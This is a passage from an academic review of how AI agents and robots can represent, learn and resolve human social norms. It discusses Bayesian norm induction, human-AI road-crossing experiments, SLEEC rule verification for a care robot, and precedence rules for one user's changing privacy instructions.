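The search also favoured artificial agents, since "multi-agent" was one of the keywords and the reviewers excluded papers from the human sciences. Researchers in human-robot interaction, by contrast, have studied social norms with people. Lawrence (2023) reviewed their findings in *The Unspoken Rules of Engagement*, and Lawrence, Jouaiti and colleagues (2025) published the review in a journal. Lawrence also ran an experiment in which people competed with a robot in a scavenger hunt. For one group, the robot took the participant's object, damaged boxes labelled "fragile", made a disruptive noise in a shared laboratory and used up part of the participant's turn.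 This group trusted the robot less, enjoyed the game less and felt more discomfort than those whose robot behaved well.

The researchers had programmed the robot to break these norms. The experiment therefore shows that people care whether a robot follows norms, but it did not test a planner that takes norms into account. Many of the planners described so far do reason about norms, but nobody has tested them with people.

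Tomic and colleagues noticed a similar split in 2018, when they compared research on multi-agent systems with research on robots. They found that most multi-agent frameworks gave agents no way to plan. Several robot planners considered people's activities, but with one notable exception they tied the norms to a particular domain.

The two fields also use different words. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) reserves "norm" for unwritten rules that develop through repeated interaction, and calls an explicit, enforced constraint a "policy". By this definition, the rule about train tickets is a policy. The study of the critic and the censor has "policy" in its title, and designers of robots that move around people often write about "social costs" or "human-aware" planning. A search for "norm" alone could miss all of this work. Alcaraz and colleagues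 checked the references in their selected papers partly because differences in vocabulary might have hidden relevant work. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the apparent gap is due to vocabulary.

Most research on planners that represent norms explicitly has probably concerned artificial agents, but not all of it has. A narrower and better supported claim is that hardly anyone has tested such a planner on people who supplied the norms themselves. Olson and colleagues have not fully done so either. They are collecting conversations between SocialBot and real users, but the experiment they report uses 1,536 dialogues that they constructed themselves.

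### Rules for other people's software

Researchers rarely explain why they left people out, so most of the reasons have to be inferred from what they say they wanted norms for and what they say they assumed about norms.

The stated purpose of this research was usually to control software. *The Current State of Normative Agent-Based Systems* (Hollander and Wu, 2011) calls social control one of the main challenges in multi-agent systems research. *A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems* (Mahmoud, Ahmad and colleagues, 2014) describes norms as a way to help groups of agents collaborate and coordinate. According to Shams and colleagues, the concept arose from the need to control undesirable behaviour by autonomous software agents in open environments. Such agents have their own goals and may be unwilling or unable to comply with norms.

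An online marketplace is an example of an open environment. Its operator cannot inspect a bidding program that a stranger wrote, but can publish rules and fine programs that break them. To test whether the rules work, a researcher needs bidding programs, not human volunteers. This is probably why the experiments did not include people.

A marketplace also has an operator who decides the rules, while a home may have nobody with that authority. A couple might share an assistant that answers the phone. He wants it to tell callers when they will be back, because his elderly father worries. She thinks this tells burglars that the house is empty. Neither has authority over the other, so a planner that ranks norms by authority cannot choose between their wishes, and one that follows the latest instruction will change its behaviour whenever either of them corrects it. Even research on identifying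 norms has paid little attention to such differences. Alcaraz and colleagues asked seven questions about their 35 papers, and the fewest papers addressed how to detect groups with different norms.

### Norms that somebody has already written down

Designers of multi-agent systems usually set the norms themselves. Winikoff and colleagues note that norms that emerge from repeated behaviour appear mostly in simulations of societies. Cordova, Taverner and colleagues (2024), in *A systematic review of norm emergence in multi-agent systems*, divide human norms into conventions such as shaking hands, social norms such as giving up a seat to an elderly person, and laws such as the duty to wear a seat belt. Much of the work on planning has used rules like the seat-belt law, which a programmer can copy from a statute. To encode the rule about giving up a seat, the programmer would have to decide how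 old or frail the other passenger must be, and whether the rule still applies if the offer might offend her.

Psychology offered little help with such decisions. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) wrote in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* that there was no cognitive model of how people represent, activate and learn norms, let alone a computational one. A designer therefore had reason to start with rules that were already explicit, although Malle and colleagues do not draw this conclusion about the earlier research.

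The assumption fails when a norm is so obvious to people that nobody mentions it. For example, a manager asks her assistant to send meeting notes to the whole department, and in the notes a colleague explains that he will be away for cancer treatment. A person would remove that sentence without being told to, or at least ask. An agent that treats everything as allowed unless a stated norm forbids it will send the notes to everyone. If the agent instead needs a stated permission for every disclosure, as SocialBot does for its users' preferences, it will not send the notes at all.

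Writing norms down in advance also makes it natural to treat them as fixed. Even if a design allows new norms, as the earthquake agent's does, someone has to tell the agent about each one.

Human norms often change without an announcement. Cordova and colleagues combine several accounts of how this happens into a life cycle. People create a norm, spread it, and come to follow it more from conviction than from fear of sanctions. Later they may abandon or alter it. Norms between particular people can change too. For example, a father might tell his assistant to send every school photograph of his daughter to her grandparents. At thirteen she begins to mind, but she tells only her friends. The assistant keeps sending the photographs because the father's instruction still stands and no record it can consult shows that anything has changed.

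### Penalties and violations that a program can read

Planners that allow violations often need a value for how bad each violation is, and in an artificial setting the designer can simply assign one, as in the earthquake and train-ticket examples. This convenience may have encouraged researchers to stay with artificial agents. That is an inference, but a plausible one, because the planners could not make their comparisons without such values.

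People punish each other in ways that are much harder to quantify. Cordova and colleagues mention disapproval, rejection and exclusion from a group, and note that the punishment may come from someone the violation did not affect. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) adds gossip and loss of reputation.

Suppose an assistant declines a wedding invitation for its user, who has a deadline that weekend, by sending the bride a standard two-line reply. She says nothing to him, but her mother complains to the rest of the family, and the following summer nobody invites him to the lake house. The assistant needed to know how much harm the reply would do before sending it. Even afterwards, it has no evidence linking the reply to the missing invitation, so if it learns from penalties, it will conclude that the reply did no harm.

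A fine deters a self-interested agent because the agent loses something it values. In the wedding example, however, the assistant loses nothing when the family turns cold, because only its user suffers. A designer can make the assistant count the user's losses as its own, but then has to find out what the user would mind losing and how much.

A planner must also be able to detect when a norm has been violated. Shams and colleagues define norms over a list of actions and assume that the agent knows every action available to it. Tomic and colleagues check norms against variables that record, for example, where an object is and whether a robot is walking. In a simulation, these facts are available without extra work because the program already stores them.

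In a real home, the relevant facts may be a matter of interpretation. A family might tell its cleaning robot not to vacuum while there are guests. The robot's camera can detect an unfamiliar man in the kitchen, but not whether he is a guest. He may be a plumber, who would not mind the noise, or a neighbour who has dropped in for a minute. The daughter's boyfriend, who arrived on Monday, may no longer count as a guest by Friday. The family would have to supply a new grounding, in Tomic and colleagues' sense, for every visitor, and its members might disagree.

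### The cost of studying people

Testing a planner in simulation takes only a computer and some time. The experiment with the critic and the censor took 120 hours of participants' time. Two people would need 128 hours to act out all 1,536 dialogues in the SocialBot experiment, at five minutes each. Olson and colleagues say they used synthetic dialogues because there were so many combinations to cover, and that collecting enough real conversations "will take quite some time".

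The problem is worse when norms change. A researcher would have to follow users for years to observe changes like Karli's as they happen, whereas a synthetic test can present all her statements within a minute.

Studies with people also need ethical review, which can limit what researchers ask. Under the protocol for SocialBot, Olson and colleagues collected preferences about food, drink and academic subjects, and avoided more sensitive matters such as politics. This sensible restriction excludes many of the cases in which people care most about discretion, since little harm follows if SocialBot tells the wrong person that somebody likes juice. Even a questionnaire may need approval. *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies* (2024) concerns norms among simulated characters, but its researchers obtained ethical approval before asking people to rate how well the parts of the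 system worked.

An agent can learn norms by trial and error, breaking them and seeing what happens. Alcaraz and colleagues point out that this may be acceptable in a simulation but causes problems in the real world, where a violation often affects others besides the agent. They think this helps to explain why most of the methods they reviewed rely on observing other agents. The claim that cost or ethical review kept the field as a whole away from people is an inference from reports about particular studies, and none of these sources contains that claim.

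Language was probably another obstacle, although this too is an inference. If an agent can't understand ordinary sentences, people can tell it their norms only through a programmer or a restricted interface, such as the shopping robot's set phrases. Alcaraz and colleagues found that methods for extracting norms from communication usually have to be redesigned or retrained for each new setting, and that only two of their 35 papers used large language models.

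Purpose and cost probably did more than language to shape the field, because they would have led researchers towards artificial agents even if those agents had understood every word. The critic shows that researchers could study human planners using only menus, if they were willing to recruit sixty people. Language models now let an agent accept a norm in everyday words, but the agent still has to find out what its user left unsaid, whom a violation would hurt and how much.

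### The case for studying artificial societies first

Artificial societies let researchers change one thing and keep everything else the same, which is a better reason to study them than convenience. Meneguzzi and colleagues trained eleven agents that differed only in the detection rate they learned from. No experimenter could control people's experience that closely. Winikoff and colleagues make a similar argument for their method, which lets researchers try many combinations of norms and look for unwanted system-wide effects before anyone relies on the system.

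Simulation also lets designers discover some of these effects when nobody can get hurt. A designer who sees Kasenberg and Scheutz's simulated vacuum cleaner abandon the broken glass can reconsider the weights before a real robot does the same and someone steps on the glass.

Mathematical results do not depend on who is involved, as long as their assumptions hold. Alcaraz and colleagues cite work by Dell'Anna and others on programs that take records of behaviour labelled acceptable or unacceptable and look for a norm that separates the two. Finding a single conditional norm that classifies every record correctly is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The problem is equally hard for records of delivery robots and of commuters, though with real commuters, people may also disagree about the labels.

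Results about search and conflict also apply to human norms, because they hold whether the norms come from a designer or from Karli. They become useful once somebody has turned her words into formal norms and supplied the facts and priorities the planner needs, which is the step where most of the difficulties with people arise.

Findings about how people will react carry over much less well. Nobody could have predicted from a proof about the censor that some users would keep testing what it let through. Replacing the people with AI agents does not obviously solve this. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) presents a method for repeating studies of human norms with AI agents, which requires the experimenter to specify many things that human participants bring with them. For example, the agents' memory has a fixed character limit, whereas people remember an earlier conversation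 imperfectly. The agents also take turns and get equal opportunities to speak. An agreement they reach under these conditions may differ from one reached by people who talk freely, when a confident person does most of the talking.

The most direct argument for applying the results to people comes from Tomic and colleagues' football institution, which can govern children, robots or a mixture of the two. But football is an unusually favourable example. It resembles an artificial society more closely than a family dinner does, because its rules are written down, its penalties are fixed, and a referee announces most violations as they happen.

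Other human settings are similar to football. *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams* (2025) proposes treating programmers and AI agents as members of one normative system, with commitments that both people and machines can read. One rule would prohibit agents from submitting code that leaks private information. According to the paper, assumptions behind earlier work fail once AI agents join a team as autonomous collaborators. Even so, a software team is a promising place to try methods from artificial societies, because many of its rules are already explicit and a program can inspect much of the work. An assistant that handles a family's messages would have far fewer explicit rules to follow and far less that it could inspect.

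## How an agent can find out people's norms

Few families have written down their rules, so an agent in a home has to learn the norms by watching people or from what they tell it, unless its designers asked the people concerned before deploying it.

Watching people is the least trouble for everybody, but it only shows the agent which behaviour is common. In many offices people leave dirty mugs in the sink and resent each other for it, so an agent that copied them would be doing something they dislike. The agent also can't assume that behaviour it never sees is forbidden, since people who keep the windows shut all winter are probably just avoiding the cold.

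### Inferring rules from behaviour

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built an agent that learns norms by observation. It assumes that everyone in a group follows the same norms while pursuing their own interests, so if somebody passes up something she would presumably like, a norm may be the reason. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms* (2019) had already hypothesized that people understand norms this way.

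The agents live in a simulated world with apple orchards and a river. Eating an apple earns one point. Apples grow back more slowly when the river is dirty, but cleaning it earns no points directly. Each agent looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian", and some norms apply to only one of these roles. For example, once more than 30% of the river is polluted, a cleaner must clean it within 20 time steps. Farmers must pay cleaners in apples, and nobody may take apples from another agent's territory.

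The learner starts with a list of 68 candidate rules, 31 of them prohibitions and 37 obligations. It gives each a probability of 0.05 of being in force. Whenever another agent acts, the learner updates its belief in every rule $\nu$ separately:

$$P_{\text{new}}(\nu) \;\propto\; \pi(a \mid h, s, \nu)\; P_{\text{old}}(\nu)$$

Here $\pi(a \mid h, s, \nu)$ is the probability that the other agent would choose action $a$ in state $s$, after the history $h$, if the rule were in force. The learner estimates this by calculating how good each action would be for that agent, including a penalty for violations, and assuming that better actions are more likely.

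Suppose, with invented figures, that agents walk past a neighbour's apple tree 90% of the time if there is a ban on taking other people's apples, and 30% of the time if there is none. Each time the learner sees somebody walk past, the odds that the ban exists triple.

| Times seen walking past | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the ban | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

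If the learner then sees one agent take an apple, its belief that there is a ban falls to 0.85, because an agent is seven times as likely to take one without the ban (70% against 10%). If two more agents walk past without taking one, the belief rises to 0.98.

The result depends heavily on the 30% figure, which reflects what the learner thinks agents want. If the apples were rotten, agents would walk past 90% of the time with or without a ban, so seeing them do so should leave the belief at 0.05. A learner that didn't know the apples were rotten would end up believing in a ban that does not exist.

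### Acting on an uncertain norm

An agent that is unsure which rules are in force could in principle decide how to act by weighing every combination of rules by its probability, but 68 rules have about $3 \times 10^{20}$ combinations. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan instead use a threshold, so the learner obeys a rule if it gives the rule a probability of at least 0.95 and otherwise ignores it. In the invented example, the learner would start leaving other agents' apples alone after the sixth observation, stop after the theft, and start again two observations later.

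The right threshold depends on what each mistake costs. If breaking a real norm costs $C$ and obeying an imaginary one costs $c$, an agent with belief $p$ should obey when $pC > (1-p)c$, which means

$$p > \frac{c}{c + C}$$

A threshold of 0.95 therefore makes sense only if needless obedience is 19 times as bad as a violation. For Karli's medical records, a violation is surely worse than needless obedience. If an unwanted disclosure were 50 times as bad as needless silence, the agent should keep quiet whenever the probability of a ban exceeded about 0.02.

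A threshold that low would not work for every rule. The 68 candidate rules include four that forbid moving while facing north, east, south or west. If each starts with a probability of 0.05, an agent with a threshold of 0.02 would obey all four and never move. An agent that learns norms among people would need different thresholds for different norms, and somebody would have to estimate the consequences of setting each one too high or too low.

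Once the agent has settled on its norms, it normally gathers apples and penalizes plans that violate prohibitions. When an obligation comes into force, such as the duty to clean the river, the agent stops gathering and plans the most efficient way to fulfil it, still taking the prohibitions into account. It then goes back to gathering. The agent handles multiple obligations in the order in which they arose. This keeps the planning simple, but the agent doesn't prepare for duties it can predict. It may also miss an urgent deadline while it works on an older obligation that could wait, a problem that N-2APL's scheduler is designed to avoid.

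### What the learner got right and wrong

In their main experiment, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan had one learner watch three experienced agents for 300 steps, and they ran each condition 13 times. When the experienced agents practised five norms, the learner came to believe in 83% of them, but only 32% of the norms it believed in were real. These averages correspond to about four real norms and nine false ones. As the learner watched for longer, it found more of the real norms but also came to believe in more false ones. A quarter of the way through, it had found only 25% of the real norms, but 47% of the norms it believed in were real.

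Some of the errors are harmless. If cleaners must act when pollution passes 30%, they must also act when it passes 40%, so a learner that believes both rules will behave correctly. The learner cannot detect that the second rule is redundant because it updates each rule separately.

Other errors would matter more. The cleaners rarely let pollution get very high, and the learner sometimes mistook the agents' avoidance of that situation for a ban on moving when more than 55% of the river was polluted. It also often missed a real norm, the farmers' duty to pay the cleaners in apples, because farmers had to run after the cleaners to hand the apples over and found this hard to do. Its average belief in the duty was only 0.4 at the end.

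Still, 300 steps is very little experience. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan compare it with the millions of steps that agents need if they learn norms by trial and error without a model of the world. But their learner had the advantage of seeing everything that happened, having a reasonably accurate model of the other agents, and starting with a list of candidate norms that included the right ones. Every participant was a program, and the experienced agents were certain of their norms.

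A further experiment gave the agents limited lifespans, so that newcomers had to learn from whoever was still alive. The ban on picking apples where few were left persisted even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations disappeared even with lifespans of 600 steps. Instead of using a threshold, these agents drew a new set of norms at random every ten steps, with more probable norms more likely to be drawn. An agent that was halfway through an obligation abandoned it if that obligation wasn't drawn again, which left newcomers with fewer examples to learn from.

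Three learners that started without any norms also came to agree on some, including a useless ban on moving while facing east. Each learner tried out possible norms and treated the others' behaviour as evidence, so a rule could spread even if it benefited no agent.

### Pedestrians and drivers

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed a computer game to collect data from people for *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*. One player controls a pedestrian and the other a car, and the two approach the same crossing at right angles. The players can only change their speed. Each starts with 50 points and loses some while speeding up or slowing down. The first to cross gains 50 points. If they collide, both lose all their points, and the driver gets a penalty of 100 points and the pedestrian one of 150. Ninety-six people played 3,456 games against each other,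 and each game lasted about six seconds.

Yang and colleagues sorted the games by the players' combined score and compared the good games with the bad ones. In good games, the outcome became predictable early. One player pressed ahead while the other gave way, and the player with the better starting position or speed usually went first.

They turned these observations into numbers. For predictability, they trained a neural network to estimate the probability $p_i$ of each outcome (pedestrian first, car first or collision) and calculated the entropy

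$$h = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

which is 0 when one outcome is certain and about 1.58 when all three are equally likely. To measure how the players balanced their own interests against each other's, they computed an angle for each player from both players' speeds, with 0° for selfish and 90° for altruistic. In a good game the two angles add up to about 90°. The formula has a flaw, though. If both players behave identically and travel at exactly the average speed, each gets an angle of 45°. The sum is then 90°, although from an even start they are about to collide.

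The researchers, not the agent, extracted these principles. They wrote them into the instructions for five language models and asked the models to choose speeds at 6,924 moments from the recorded games. The models were too slow to play live, so Yang and colleagues trained small networks to imitate one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and had 24 new participants play against these networks. The participants thought they might be playing against each other.

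When the agent's instructions included the norms, it and its human partner together scored almost four times as many points as when the instructions gave a plain description of the game, and 43% more than pairs of people. The published percentages imply that people playing each other averaged about 42 points each, while the agent given the norms averaged about 52. Its human partners averaged 68, so they gained more than the agent did.

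The comparison with human pairs may overstate the norms' importance. An agent given the norms improved by only 12% on the total of an agent told simply to give more weight to avoiding collisions than to crossing. The instructions with the norms also included the entropy and the angles, which the other instructions left out, so some of the improvement may have come from this extra information about how the game was going.

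Yang and colleagues trained other networks simply to imitate the human games, then had all the networks play each other. None of the imitating networks matched the norm-guided one. The network trained only on the best games did worse than those also trained on poorer ones, probably because its training games didn't include players recovering from a bad start.

### Common behaviour and approved behaviour

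All of these results are measured in points, and a high score does not mean that anyone approved of how the other player behaved. In the game, the car tended to go first even when the two started equal, and it had less to lose in a collision. Yang and colleagues therefore advised that a car may assert itself and a pedestrian should be more willing to yield. This can prevent deadlock, but a driver who claimed priority on a real street because the pedestrian would be hurt more in a collision would be bullying the pedestrian.

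A norm that people approve of but often break is hard to learn by watching. In the apple example, the learner multiplies the odds of a ban by three each time an agent walks past the tree, and divides them by seven each time an agent steals. If agents steal on more than about 36% of occasions, the learner's belief in the ban will tend to fall, even if they all think stealing is wrong. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's definition also makes such norms hard to learn, because their learner looks only for norms that agents comply with at or above a set frequency, which would exclude the norm about washing up one's mug.

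An agent could learn more by watching how people react. A colleague's sigh at the sink is better evidence of the norm than the mugs are. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan agree that punishment and approval are evidence of a norm, although their experiments included neither. But people often hide their disapproval or express it later, as the bride's family did in the wedding example.

The agent must also work out whom a norm binds. *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do* uses an experiment with adults and a Bayesian model to study how people decide whether a norm applies only to certain groups. This is harder for a robot, because it may not belong to any of the groups it watches. In a restaurant, for example, waiters walk into the kitchen and customers do not. A robot that carries plates should probably follow the waiters' norm, but one that a customer brings to help her walk should not.

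### Hearing what is allowed

People can settle many of these questions by saying what they approve of. In *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle propose a way to combine such answers with other evidence. They attach every norm to a context and give the norm an interval instead of a single probability. The interval runs from the share of the evidence that supports the norm to the share that does not contradict it.

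In their library example, the ban on yelling has the interval [0.9, 1] and the ban on talking has [0.3, 0.6]. The second interval could arise if 30% of the evidence supported the ban, 40% counted against it and 30% left the question open. If the agent has no evidence, the interval is [0, 1], whereas evenly divided evidence gives [0.5, 0.5]. A single probability might be 0.5 in both cases, but the interval lets an agent distinguish an action that people disagree about from one it has never seen. It could then ask people about the unfamiliar action.

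Sarathy and colleagues collected data from people in two experiments. In the first, 100 participants looked at pictures of places such as a library, a jogging path and a boardroom, and listed what people there may do, must not do or are supposed to do. In the second, 360 participants judged whether actions were permitted, required or prohibited in these places. The answers depended heavily on the place. Among the actions listed most often, 95% of the required ones and 84% of the permitted ones came up for only one scene. Walking, for example, was acceptable in the library but hardly so in the boardroom.

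Sarathy and colleagues describe their method as learning from observation, but its data are people's answers to the question of whether something is permitted. These answers suit their purposes better than observed behaviour would, because they record approval directly. The method is also meant to accept observed behaviour, which raises the old problem that people can act in line with a norm without endorsing it. Sarathy and colleagues suggest that an agent can take a person's silence in a library as an endorsement of the duty to be quiet, but the person may just have nobody to talk to.

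People's answers can also be wrong or dishonest. The method can give sources different weights, but somebody has to decide how much weight each one deserves. After each answer, the agent's new belief is a weighted average of its old belief and the one the answer supports. Suppose the agent's belief in a norm is 0.9 and each new answer has a weight of 0.1. Each denial then reduces the belief by a tenth, so ten denials in a row bring it down to 0.31. If the agent treated each denial as a separate source, one person could make it abandon a norm that almost everyone accepts by repeating a lie ten times. To prevent this, the agent could count each person once, or keep certain norms whatever anyone tells it.

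An agent can also combine what it is told with what it observes. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that a language model could turn a statement or a legal text into starting beliefs for their learner. If a trustworthy neighbour's warning raised the initial probability of the apple ban from 0.05 to 0.8, the learner would need to see only two agents walk past the tree, instead of six, before the probability passed the threshold. There may be nothing to observe for a private matter such as Karli's medical records. Olson and colleagues rely on what she says and update her norms as new statements arrive.

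### Asking before deployment

Some norms are too important for an agent to learn by making mistakes, such as when a care robot should call an ambulance. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) describe a process for settling such norms in advance. They shorten the five adjectives to SLEEC.

The developers first list what the agent can perceive and do. They then meet lawyers, ethicists, regulators, users and others to turn general principles into rules about those capabilities. For example, respect for a person's autonomy becomes a requirement to get her assent, which the agent can check by speech recognition. The developers use software tools to find faults in the rules, then build the rules into the agent's training and into guardrails that restrict what it does while it operates. Finally, they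 verify that the design obeys the rules. If any stage fails and they can't fix the problem by returning to an earlier one, they cancel the agent, which Calinescu and colleagues regard as a good outcome.

Their example is a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. The researchers who built the prototype chose its tasks together with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. The table shows three of the robot's rules.

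| When | The robot must | Exception in the first version | Exception after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is meal time | Tell the user within 10 minutes | If she is busy, remind her later | The same |
| The smoke alarm sounds | Call emergency support within 2 minutes | None | None |
| Someone is on the floor | Call emergency support within 4 minutes | If she does not assent, do not call for 4 minutes | If she is responsive and does not assent, do not call for 1 minute |

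One tool, which compares rules in pairs, found that the second and third could conflict. If the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later, the robot must call within three minutes of the fall but must not call until four minutes after it. Another tool, which checks whether the rules together prevent something the robot is supposed to do, found that the robot could never call for help when the person was unconscious, because she could not assent. The revised rule lets it call if she does not respond to a question such as "Are you okay?" SocialBot would need a similar exception for emergencies.

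The change made to handle fires has a side effect that Calinescu and colleagues do not discuss. If a woman slips, feels fine and tells the robot not to call anyone, the original rule required the robot to respect her wishes for four minutes. The revised rule requires this for only one minute, even when there is no fire. The developers could have kept the four minutes and made an exception for fire. The checkers can prove that a set of rules is consistent, but not that it is the set people wanted, so somebody has to explain to the users what has changed.

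The final check compares a model of the robot's design with the rules. In the example, the engineers had let the robot continue its current task before dealing with an emergency. The tool produced a sequence of events in which the robot was fetching ingredients when the user fell, and the call came after five minutes instead of four.

Asking people in advance reveals more about what they approve of than watching them does, but the answers come only from people the developers invited and cover only situations someone anticipated. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that a particular user's preferences may remain unknown until the robot is in use, and they list adapting to them as an open problem. For example, one user may want the robot to call for help after every fall, while another may not because she is tired of people fussing over her.

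## Following one person's changing instructions

An agent that adapts to one user has to handle instructions that arrive months apart and contradict each other, as Karli's do. Olson and colleagues use all her statements to infer what she now considers permissible, and make the agent's plan depend on what they infer. They released the 2026 paper in May as a preprint, before peer review. The 2025 conference version is only three pages long but gives two of the central rules in more detail.

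### From a sentence to a norm frame

Olson and colleagues call the record of each of Karli's sentences a norm frame. Each frame has a time stamp showing when the agent created it, and the agent keeps the frames in a separate store of beliefs for each user. The frame for her sentence about her husband does not name him, so if Karli divorces and remarries, and the agent knows this, her permission applies to her new husband instead, without her having to restate it.

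In *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, Olson and Forbus (2022) explain how a program can fill the frame's slots for context, behaviour and verdict. A parser works out the sentence's grammar and lists each word's possible meanings. The program then looks for a word that expresses a verdict, a behaviour the verdict applies to, and possibly a place. In "Do not eat on the bus", the negation gives the verdict, "eat" the behaviour and "on the bus" the context. This search also helps with ambiguous words, such as "run" in "You can run in the park". The verb could refer to flowing water, but the program drops that meaning because it is looking for a human action.

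| Wording | Verdict |
|---|---|
| "Ought to", "should", "must", or a bare command such as "Sit in church" | Obligatory |
| "Can", "may" | Optional |
| "Should not", "must not", "cannot", "do not" | Impermissible |

The program reads "may" as "optional" because a speaker who meant "must" would presumably have said so.

Olson and Forbus tested the program on 100 sentences that introduced a norm or said how common some behaviour was, and on 135 that did neither. It recognised all of the 100 and wrongly found a norm in four of the others. But the researchers had written or simplified many of the sentences and made sure that every pattern appeared. Karli might instead say, "I'd rather my mother didn't hear about this," which contains none of the listed words. A program could also mistake "You can share my records from the settings menu" for a permission because it contains "can," although the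 sentence explains how some software works. Olson and Forbus acknowledge that "can" also expresses physical possibility and "must" practical necessity.

### What the agent assumes when nobody has said anything

Most things an agent could do will never come up in conversation, so the agent needs a default rule for them. Olson and colleagues offer two. Under *prohibitive closure*, the agent may do something only if it can prove that the person considers it permissible. Under *permissive closure*, the agent may do anything unless it can prove that the person considers it impermissible.

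Prohibitive closure suits private information. Before Karli has given any instructions about her medical records, the agent should not give them to whoever asks. Permissive closure suits harmless acts such as walking and sitting, since a household robot that needed permission for every step could barely move around the house. Somebody has to decide in advance which kinds of act get which default, and some are hard to place. For example, moving Karli's keys from the table to a hook might help her, but it might also leave her unable to find them.

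The choice between the two defaults matters mainly for acts that nobody has mentioned. When one permission and one prohibition both cover an act, the defaults give the same verdict.

### When a prohibition defeats a permission

In this design, the agent never starts a plan because of a norm, so Olson and colleagues treat both "must" and "may" as permissions. Conflicts can then arise only between permissions and prohibitions.

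A permission lets the agent do something if it applies in the situation, covers the act, and no prohibition defeats it. The 2025 version by Olson and colleagues prints the two rules of defeat in full. A prohibition that applies in the situation defeats a permission in either of these cases:

- The person stated the prohibition later, and it is at least as broad as the permission.
- The prohibition covers the act in question but is not at least as broad as the permission. The order of the statements makes no difference here.

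One norm is at least as broad as another if every act that the other covers is also an act that it covers. Telling Karli's husband about her prescriptions always means sharing part of her medical records, so a ban on sharing the records is broader than a permission to tell him. (The 2026 paper says that the broader norm "subsumes" the narrower one. Its formal definition of the word has the relation backwards, but its proofs use it in this sense.)

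Under these rules together, a permission remains in force despite a prohibition on the same act only if the permission came later and is no broader than the prohibition. The four theorems in the 2026 paper cover each case.

| The permission is | Permission stated later | Prohibition stated later |
|---|---|---|
| As broad as the prohibition, or narrower | The permission makes an exception (theorem 1) | The prohibition cancels the permission (theorem 2) |
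| Broader than the prohibition | The prohibition makes an exception (theorem 3) | The same (theorem 3) |
| Neither, but the two overlap | The agent may not act where they overlap (theorem 4) | The same (theorem 4) |

In theorem 1, the ban came before the permission, so it cannot defeat the permission as a later statement. The other rule does not apply either, because the ban is at least as broad as the permission. If the person never stated a ban, nothing can defeat the permission, and the permission makes an exception to the prohibitive default. In theorem 2, the ban came after the permission and is at least as broad, which is the first case in the list.

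Theorems 3 and 4 depend on the second case. If Karli says, "You may share my medical records," and also, "Do not tell my husband what prescriptions I am taking," the ban holds whichever she said first, because it is narrower than the permission. For theorem 4, Olson and colleagues combine the same permission with "Do not upset my husband." These two instructions overlap only partly, since most disclosures don't upset him and most things that upset him don't involve her records. The agent may share the records unless doing so would upset him.

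These rules lean towards withholding information. A narrow prohibition always holds despite a broad permission, but a narrow permission holds despite a broad prohibition only if it came later. This bias is sensible for private information, but it would make a household robot needlessly cautious.

In *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024) called the principle that a specific norm overrides a general one a red herring, because they found no real conflict in the cases where it seemed to work. In their calculus, "cooking is optional" does not imply that every way of cooking is permissible, so a ban on cooking vegetables does not contradict it. Under the 2026 rules, by contrast, permission to share medical records covers every kind of sharing. An agent needs this inference to use a general permission, since any actual disclosure is more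 specific than "sharing medical records". But it also means that a narrower ban contradicts the permission, and the second rule of defeat resolves that conflict in favour of the ban.

The stronger conclusion can also go too far. If Karli's husband asks about her prescriptions at a dinner party, answering aloud is one way of telling him, so her permission covers it. Her earlier ban on sharing her records can't override that permission, because the permission came later and is narrower. To protect her privacy from the guests, the agent would have to treat what they overhear as a separate disclosure.

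### Karli's statements in order and out of order

With prohibitive closure, Karli's initial ban on sharing her medical records changes nothing in practice, because the agent would not have shared them anyway. Her permission to tell her husband about her prescriptions is later and narrower than the ban, so by theorem 1 it creates an exception to the ban. The agent still may not tell him about her health conditions. Her last statement, about her children, adds another exception in the same way.

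The two permissions don't conflict, so the outcome depends only on when she states the ban.

| Order of the statements | May the agent tell her husband about her prescriptions? | May it tell her children about her health conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban, then both permissions | Yes | Yes |
| Husband, ban, children | No | Yes |
| Children, ban, husband | Yes | No |
| Both permissions, then the ban | No | No |

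Under theorem 2, a ban that comes last cancels everything before it, however specific. The 2024 calculus gives the same result. If someone says, "You must help cook vegetables on Monday," and later forbids cooking vegetables in the morning, the duty lapses for Monday morning. Olson and colleagues interpret such a speaker as completely overriding the earlier instruction.

Sometimes the speaker is doing that. If Karli and her husband have separated on bad terms and she says, "Do not share my medical records," she may well mean him in particular. If the agent always preferred the specific norm, it would keep telling him about her prescriptions. But suppose she once told the agent that it must tell her doctors about her penicillin allergy. Two years later, annoyed by a cousin's questions, she says, "Do not share my medical records." The agent will now keep the allergy from her doctors, although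 she was only thinking of the cousin.

No fixed rule about order can handle both cases, because she says the same sentence in each and only her intention differs. But the agent stores each norm separately, so it could list the permissions that a new ban would cancel and ask her whether she wants to keep any.

The rules compare how broad the behaviours are but not the contexts, so whether an exception survives can depend on where the parser puts it. Suppose Karli says, "Do not share my medical records with my boss," and later, "You may share my medical records." The boss is part of the behaviour, so the ban is narrower than the permission and survives. If she had instead said, "Do not share my medical records while I am at work," the condition would be part of the context. Both norms would then concern the same behaviour, so the later permission would override the ban, even while she is at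 work.

### Making a belief part of a plan

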